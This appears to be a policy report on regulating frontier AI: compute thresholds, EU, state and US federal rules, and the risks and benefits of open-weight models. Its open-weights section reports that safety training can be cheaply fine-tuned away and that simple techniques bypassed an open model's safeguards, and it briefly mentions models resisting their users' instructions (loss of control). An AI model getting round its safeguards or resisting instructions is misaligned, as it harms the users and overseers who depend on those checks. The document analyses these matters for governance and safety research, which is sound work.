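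Whether the law covers the 30-billion-parameter model depends on which computation counts toward its total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens of the smaller model's training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 8 × 10^23 operations and brings the smaller model's total to 3.5 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. Counting the larger model's own training as well would raise the total to about 4 × 10^25, well above the threshold. If the larger model had generated all 15 trillion tokens, generating the text would by itself have taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to exceed the threshold under the Commission's own rules. The developer could then bring the total back below the threshold by publishing the text, because the Commission exempts publicly accessible data.

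A distilled model's legal status may also depend on who makes it. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A small model that a developer distills from its own large model might therefore inherit the large model's legal status, while a similarly capable model that a rival distills from it would not.

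Casper and colleagues point out another loophole in their own proposal. If open resources are exempt, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. They would close the loophole by counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

Even with clear rules, someone has to check the compute figures that developers report. Officials could estimate the size of a training run from a cloud company's records, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether EU law gives regulators access to them. Undeclared runs are even harder to detect. Erben and colleagues suggest watching large data centres, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, but they doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements. Compute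 can be counted fairly reliably when a large company expects an audit, but less reliably when the developer is abroad or its model was trained on another model's outputs.

### Whether more compute means more capability

Strong evidence supported this premise when legislators adopted it. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, those with larger training runs were generally better at predicting text. Compute also helps forecast average scores over many tasks, though less well, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This is a problem for laws meant mainly to address a few specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen.

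Reinforcement learning has further complicated the relationship between compute and ability. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), developers once spent roughly 99% of a model's training compute on pretraining, the first stage. By early 2025, one estimate for DeepSeek's R1 put the share for later stages at about 20%. The Commission's rules and SB 53 both count this later compute, though critics sometimes suggest that compute thresholds miss it. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one spent on pretraining, so equal totals no longer imply similar models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small relative of o1 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

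The count does leave out computation at the time of use. The 30-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, so ten million tokens of reasoning take 6 × 10^17. That is less than a millionth of its training compute, yet it may determine whether the model finds the flaw in a server. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on parts of one task. Each model might be far below the threshold, and no law in the table counts their combined compute.

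In January 2025 it seemed possible that pretraining was reaching its limit. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that developers might be running out of good text and that laws built around ever-larger training runs would become less effective. The concern about pretraining has not held up well, because Cotra and Denain found in 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen faster. The warning about the laws has held up better. Claude models are among the strongest in the world, but most of those released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to McCandlish of Anthropic, so the American state threshold now misses some of the models it was meant to cover.

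Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less accurate over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, so a model could have it while staying well below the American threshold. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are far from the frontier. The threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

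California's legislators tried to deal with the first of these problems in SB 1047 by adding a cost threshold of $100 million to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, runs at half that speed on average and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $111 million, so the law covers the model. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs $56 million and the law no longer applies, although the model is just as capable. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both thresholds. Casper and colleagues would let either one trigger the law, because developers can trade cost against compute. For example, developers can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no computation, or generate it by machine, which is cheaper but takes a lot.

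### Whether capability means danger

No study has found that models become catastrophically dangerous at 10^26 operations. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The executive order set a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower, which shows that its drafters knew danger does not rise evenly with compute.

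That threshold ended with the order, and none of the surviving rules in the table replaces it. The Commission's guideline applies to models that generate language, images or video, and the state laws cover only broadly trained models. A specialised biological model could therefore pass 10^23 operations, or even 10^26, without triggering any of these rules.

Danger can also change while capability stays the same. Erben and colleagues note that an ability that is alarming when it first appears may become less so as people repair weak systems and use AI for defence. They conclude that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which officials can then examine. For this use, the premise only has to be true often enough that the models above the line are worth testing first. This is a sensible way to use a compute threshold, but it means the operation count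 alone can't justify forbidding a release.

### Which way to move the line

A fixed threshold needs updating, and the right direction depends on its purpose. A government should raise it as training runs grow if it wants to find the leading models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if it wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues chose the first aim and advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it twice a year. The presumption would then no longer cover the 400-billion-parameter model above.

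The AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers that break the rules.

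If the threshold stays fixed, companies can plan around it, though officials may spend their time on models that were impressive in 2023. The Commission can partly correct for this by letting providers argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced, but it then has to judge each case individually, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose entity-based regulation, which would cover a company because of what it spends on AI rather than because of a particular model. In their sample text, the law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and that a law could count spending on compute alone.

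They think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine, because a developer keeps changing its models and the software around them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if it is badly run. Some AI risks also lie outside any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company-wide rule can address both risks, and officials no longer have to decide when an updated model has become a new one.

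If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look. A spending trigger also avoids this problem, because a company cannot escape it by neglecting its tests. A company might instead try to split its budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, a sudden increase in small affiliates would be hard to hide.

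SB 53 and the RAISE Act are partly company-based, since they use compute to identify the model and revenue to identify the large developer. A company-based rule could use revenue or spending, and revenue is the weaker measure. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend $1.5 billion of it on training in a year and sell nothing. It would exceed the $1 billion spending threshold but would not count as a large developer in California. A company that publishes its weights may also earn little from a model that millions of people use, because other firms can host it and collect the fees.

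The more serious objection is that a small developer can build a dangerous model. At the chip prices assumed above, the 30-billion-parameter model's training run would cost about $3 million. A small company could pay for it, distil abilities from a stronger model and publish the weights without coming near any of the spending or revenue thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how models behind the frontier should be regulated. They recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. Among the surviving rules in the table, only the EU's power to designate individual models could subject this model to the strictest duties, and the Commission would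 first have to find out what the model can do.

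## What developers must do once a model is covered

A threshold determines which models or companies a rule covers, but not how much the rule requires of them. Passing 10^26 operations could require a developer to publish a document, or to get an official's approval before releasing the model. The laws and bills on frontier AI mostly combine the same six duties.

### Six duties, from publishing a plan to obtaining a licence

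The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan describing how the developer tests for severe risks, which results would worry it and what it would then do. Officials can fine a company that publishes no plan, and sometimes one that breaks its plan, but they usually have little say over the contents. Another duty is to report incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The law sets the deadline for reporting, but regulators depend on the developer's honesty because nobody else may know about the incident.

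Outside firms carry out audits. A compliance audit checks whether the company has followed its own plan, so a company whose plan was to run one easy test could pass every year. An adequacy assessment checks whether the plan is good enough.

Early access lets the government try a model before other customers get it. Officials can look for dangerous abilities and repair their own systems, but early access alone gives them no power to stop the release.

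A duty of reasonable care requires a developer to take the precautions that a careful company would take. A court usually decides whether the developer did so only after harm has happened, and the person suing normally has to prove that it did not. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but it cannot be sure beforehand that a court will find its precautions sufficient.

A developer that needs a licence can't launch until officials grant one, so a slow official delays the launch. Under the other five duties, the launch goes ahead if officials do nothing. Some laws also let officials block a model they consider dangerous. That power is weaker than licensing because officials have to act, and usually give reasons, before the developer has to stop.

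| Duty | Who judges the developer | When | If the developer refuses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Mostly the developer itself | Once the law covers it | Fine | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027. In the EU the plan goes to the regulator |
| Report incidents | The regulator | Within days of the incident | Fine | EU (2 to 15 days under the code of practice); California (15 days); New York from January 2027 (72 hours) |
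| Submit to audit | An outside firm | Usually every year | Fine | Illinois from 2028 |
| Give early access | Government testers | Before release | No stated penalty | US federal scheme, voluntary |
| Take reasonable care | A court | Usually after harm | Damages or a penalty | Proposed in US Senate talks |
| Obtain a licence | A regulator | Before release | The release is illegal | Proposed in the US MONITOR Act |

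China already has something close to licensing for many public AI services. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, and in practice they wait for approval before launching. But the review focuses on the content a service produces, especially political content, and much less on weapons or cyberattacks.

### Duties in the EU and the American states

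The EU's AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends.

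The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and it may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by about the time it goes on the market. The company must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it has already assessed a model that is about as safe or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release.

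The Commission's main powers come afterwards, when it can demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. These are the strongest powers in any Western law in the table, but they do not amount to licensing.

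California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including models it has not yet released.

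The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer violates the law by breaking a published promise, but generally not by making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication still has some value because journalists, investors and rival companies can compare the frameworks, and employees who report serious dangers have legal protection.

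New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California. The state has opened registration for large developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated away that ban, which was the one rule that could have made a release unlawful.

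Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A model released in early 2027 could be obsolete before an auditor examines its developer.

None of the three state laws requires official approval before release or imposes the general duty of reasonable care that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

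### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The federal government has no equivalent statute. It relies on Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary early access to "covered frontier models", those that reach a secret threshold in the classified cyber test. Because the label depends only on cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but was poor at computer intrusion.

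Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can cooperate with the government in three ways. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

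A draft from May allowed an access period of up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release "to other trusted partners", although people often describe them as a review before public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March, the government could have access from 30 January. The order sets no date for public release and no limit on how long the banks could have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a developer and the government could keep a model within this small circle indefinitely.

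The order does not penalise developers that decline to take part, but it gives those that do few protections. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that companies have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that received a favourable answer about its model could not hold the government to it.

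One clause of the order stops officials from using its section on frontier models as the legal basis for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not take away powers that Congress has given officials in other laws, and a later section of the order expressly preserves those powers. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

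### The unpublished framework and the release of GPT-5.6

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework reportedly exempts open models.

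*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The government soon released 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Gary Marcus thought revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In the autumn the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework adds anything to the order, such as a waiting period before public release or a consequence for companies that refuse.

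The best evidence of how the government uses early access is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came before the framework was finished. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence. The request went further than the text of the order, which includes no step for the government to approve a public release.

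The White House has since added more voluntary commitments. On 29 September it announced a second executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force responsible for the accord told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

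On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. The six companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and meet further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If they keep to this schedule, auditors will be at work at least a year before Illinois requires its first audit. But the accord is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

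### Whether the voluntary scheme is licensing in practice

In an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the government showed in June that it would act against a developer, by restricting Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI then limited its own launch when officials asked. Together, he says, these steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them.

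Conner makes a similar case in Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The two articles therefore give one critic's view, but others make similar points. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a survey of new federal bills, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

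Conner's account of what happened to GPT-5.6 is well supported, because OpenAI and Altman both described the government's request in public. His explanation of why OpenAI agreed is less certain. The timing suggests that the company feared being treated as Anthropic was, but it may also have wanted good relations with a major customer, or thought the request reasonable. Conner acknowledges that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. One delayed launch is also weak evidence of a general system, even if it is the most relevant case available.

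Just Security's article, published in June before the framework was ready, complains instead that the largest developers have good reasons to cooperate, because they help design the rules and become or choose the trusted partners while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. On the day of the order, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of previews of the framework, which fits Just Security's argument.

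Conner describes developers as cooperating out of fear, while Just Security describes them as cooperating for advantage. The same company could have both motives, but they lead to different remedies. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That would help a company under pressure. Just Security warns that making the present process mandatory would only entrench the firms already taking part in it.

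The two also bear on whether the government could legally require a licence. Just Security argues that it could not do so without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That seems right for a licence based on the June order alone, but the argument is less reassuring when officials can turn to an existing law, as they did with export controls. A developer who doubts that a formal licence would be lawful may still worry about what else the government might do.

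The administration says it is working with companies instead of regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made this case when the September accord appeared. The White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the country's lead in AI. On this view, early access gives hospitals and banks time to repair their systems before attackers can use a new model, and companies agree to it because they share that aim.

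Speed is the best argument for this approach. The agencies had a framework within two months, and the delay to GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. By contrast, the main House bill would give officials 180 days after enactment to write several of its rules and would not require companies to publish their safety frameworks for a year. A frontier model can be out of date by then. Officials can also tailor an informal request to the particular danger, which legislators would have to describe in advance.

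The government has good reason to keep the cyber tests themselves secret, but it has also withheld the length of the review, the name of the official who decides and the consequences of refusal. Publishing these details would not help attackers or spoil the tests. Secrecy about procedure also makes it harder to answer the accusation of favouritism. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) disclosed in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

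The scheme is not strictly licensing, because a developer can release a model without approval and not violate the order. But the practical effect was similar for GPT-5.6, because the company waited until the government was ready. It waited without the protections that usually come with a licence, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and an appeal. Critics who want those protections are in effect asking for a more formal system, which some of the bills in Congress would create.

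### Federal bills and the power to block a model

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It imposes heavier duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

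The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must in addition hire an independent verification organisation, which assesses whether the company's precautions are good enough and reports at least every six months. The government would license these organisations but not the models.

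The bill also forbids a large developer from building or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The bill gives officials no power to reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

The assessors would accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. The standard would be difficult to apply because current tests cannot reliably distinguish between those probabilities, so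 two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. It would also tolerate more risk from a model with larger expected benefits.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, only the Secretary of Commerce could block a model, and only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Either order could bar the developer from releasing the model or using it internally. The developer could seek a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

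This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic on those grounds, though it might still have relied on a different national-security reason.

The July bill would have overridden much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action by early September. Trahan has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

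The table compares the July text and its revision with three other proposals.

| Proposal | Main duty | Power to block a model | Effect on state laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Reports; audits and outside assessment for larger developers | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days | Overrides closely related laws | No recorded committee vote by September |
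| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification | Federal government | Keeps stronger laws | New version from Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Regulator, by withholding approval | Keeps stronger laws | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care | Federal government | Overrides state AI laws | No agreed bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | A court, at the government's request | Overrides some laws | Anthropic revising it |

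The Senate talks aimed to combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September report based on a Reuters story. The combination makes sense because a duty of care works mainly through lawsuits after harm has happened, which is too late for a catastrophe, while a blocking power does little about the more ordinary failures that a careful company would prevent. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the talks have stalled. Hashim and colleagues did not include the negotiators' draft among the three serious frontier AI bills they listed on 4 December.

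Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, whose July text let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Requiring a court ruling first protects a developer better against political pressure, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge considered the evidence. Anthropic said that what the draft said on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

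Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these proposals that would create a full licensing system, with independent organisations verifying models before approval. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft and the third bill on Hashim and colleagues' list, would have government staff test models inside the companies. Both arrived too late to make much progress in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

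## What changes when the weights are public

Most of the duties in these laws and bills assume that a developer still controls its model after launch. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control over every downloaded copy.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) names five properties that set open models apart. As Zhang summarises them, more people can use the model, they can customise it more thoroughly, and they can adapt and run it on their own machines, while the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. These properties are hard to sort into benefits and drawbacks. Because the developer cannot monitor use, a hospital can keep its patient records private, but a criminal can also use the model without the developer seeing what they do with it.

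### Control that the developer loses

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Nobody has a way to delete the copies on other people's computers. Licence terms are a weak substitute for withdrawing a model. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that someone used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

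The danger from an irreversible release can fade. A downloaded model stays the same while people repair the software it could once break into, so it probably becomes less useful to hackers. This is less reassuring for biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer than a software update. Hardware also limits who can use the largest models at first. Tse and colleagues think misuse of these models is mainly a concern with well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But this protection is short-lived. A study on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

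The developer also loses its safeguards, because users can train away the model's refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model by fine-tuning it through its provider's API, but a provider can notice such an attempt and cut off the customer. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's refusals. A safety test of the original model is therefore a poor guide to the altered copies that people run.

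Newer models have done no better. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two leading open models in mid-2026 and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that their safeguards were barely an obstacle. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published this comparison and competes with Z.ai, so the contrast deserves some caution. The figures also describe the model as Z.ai released it, and a capable attacker could retrain the weights to remove the safeguards entirely.

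One possible answer is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

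This is probably the most encouraging result so far on safeguards for open models. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool, so filtering does less to limit an agent that can browse the web. The models were also small by current standards. The method suits biology better than hacking, because hacking skills build on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

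Nobody can monitor how people use downloaded copies of a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) reported that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. A hosted provider can put a hidden mark in every image its model makes, but a person who runs the model at home can leave the mark out, which makes deepfakes harder to trace. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had come to light, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The warning is fair because misuse can go unseen, although the possibility of unseen misuse isn't evidence of harm either.

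Finally, developers lose the ability to ensure that flaws are repaired, because nobody has to install the corrected version of an open model. Tse and colleagues worry that a flaw in one popular model could cause failures in many products at once. It is hard to know how many users ignore such updates, again because nobody can observe those users.

Publishing weights may not affect some dangers. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework's list because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in open release, but the reasoning is plausible because a model that resists its user's instructions could also do so on the developer's servers.

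### Evidence for the benefits of openness

The most direct argument for releasing weights is that it enables outside research. Scientists need the weights to study how a model works internally, and an ordinary API does not provide them. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open models for some of its safety research. Outsiders can also check whether a developer's claims about its model are true.

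There is good evidence that open models are cheap. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones for routine tasks. In AISI's testing, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June 2026, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

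It is less clear how much of this is due to openness. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese developers built much of their apparent progress on capabilities extracted from American models, and that state policy and capital support them. A subsidised closed model could also be cheap. But once the weights are public, any company with the hardware can offer the model as a service, which should keep prices down even if the original developer wants to raise them.

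Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open models contribute to the wider economy, so they relied on research about open-source software, including an estimate that it will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Open-source software is a reasonable analogy, but the estimate doesn't measure the economic effect of AI models.

Open models offer privacy and local control because users can run them on their own machines. A hospital that does so sends no patient data to the developer, and a clinic with a poor internet connection can keep working. People can also adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. AISI adds that an open model is dependable to build on, because the provider cannot change or discontinue it. The suspension of Fable 5 in June, for example, would not have disrupted a business that had built its product on downloaded weights.

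Smaller organisations may find this control hard to use with frontier models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the weights alone take 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent a hosted copy from another company and give up some privacy, though they can still change hosts.

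The most debated benefit of open weights is their use in defence. In a letter, Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers lose control of open weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion after hosted models had refused much of the work, which supports this argument.

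The largest reported success for defenders, however, came from a closed model. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders can evidently do a lot without public weights if they have access to a closed model. The argument for public weights is stronger for defenders without that access, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that even a well-known company can be among them.

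Attackers benefit as well. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the fix before all users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, with about $1,000 of compute for each. The defenders had found the flaws first, but users were exposed until they received the fixes.

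### How far open models trail closed ones

The time lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If hackers can download a model with a given ability six months after that ability first appears in a closed model, banks and software companies with access to the closed model have six months to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit.

AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in two ways. It gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested models on attacks against simulated networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a model from almost seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. The networks also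 had no human defenders, so a model that did well there might fail against a well-guarded company.

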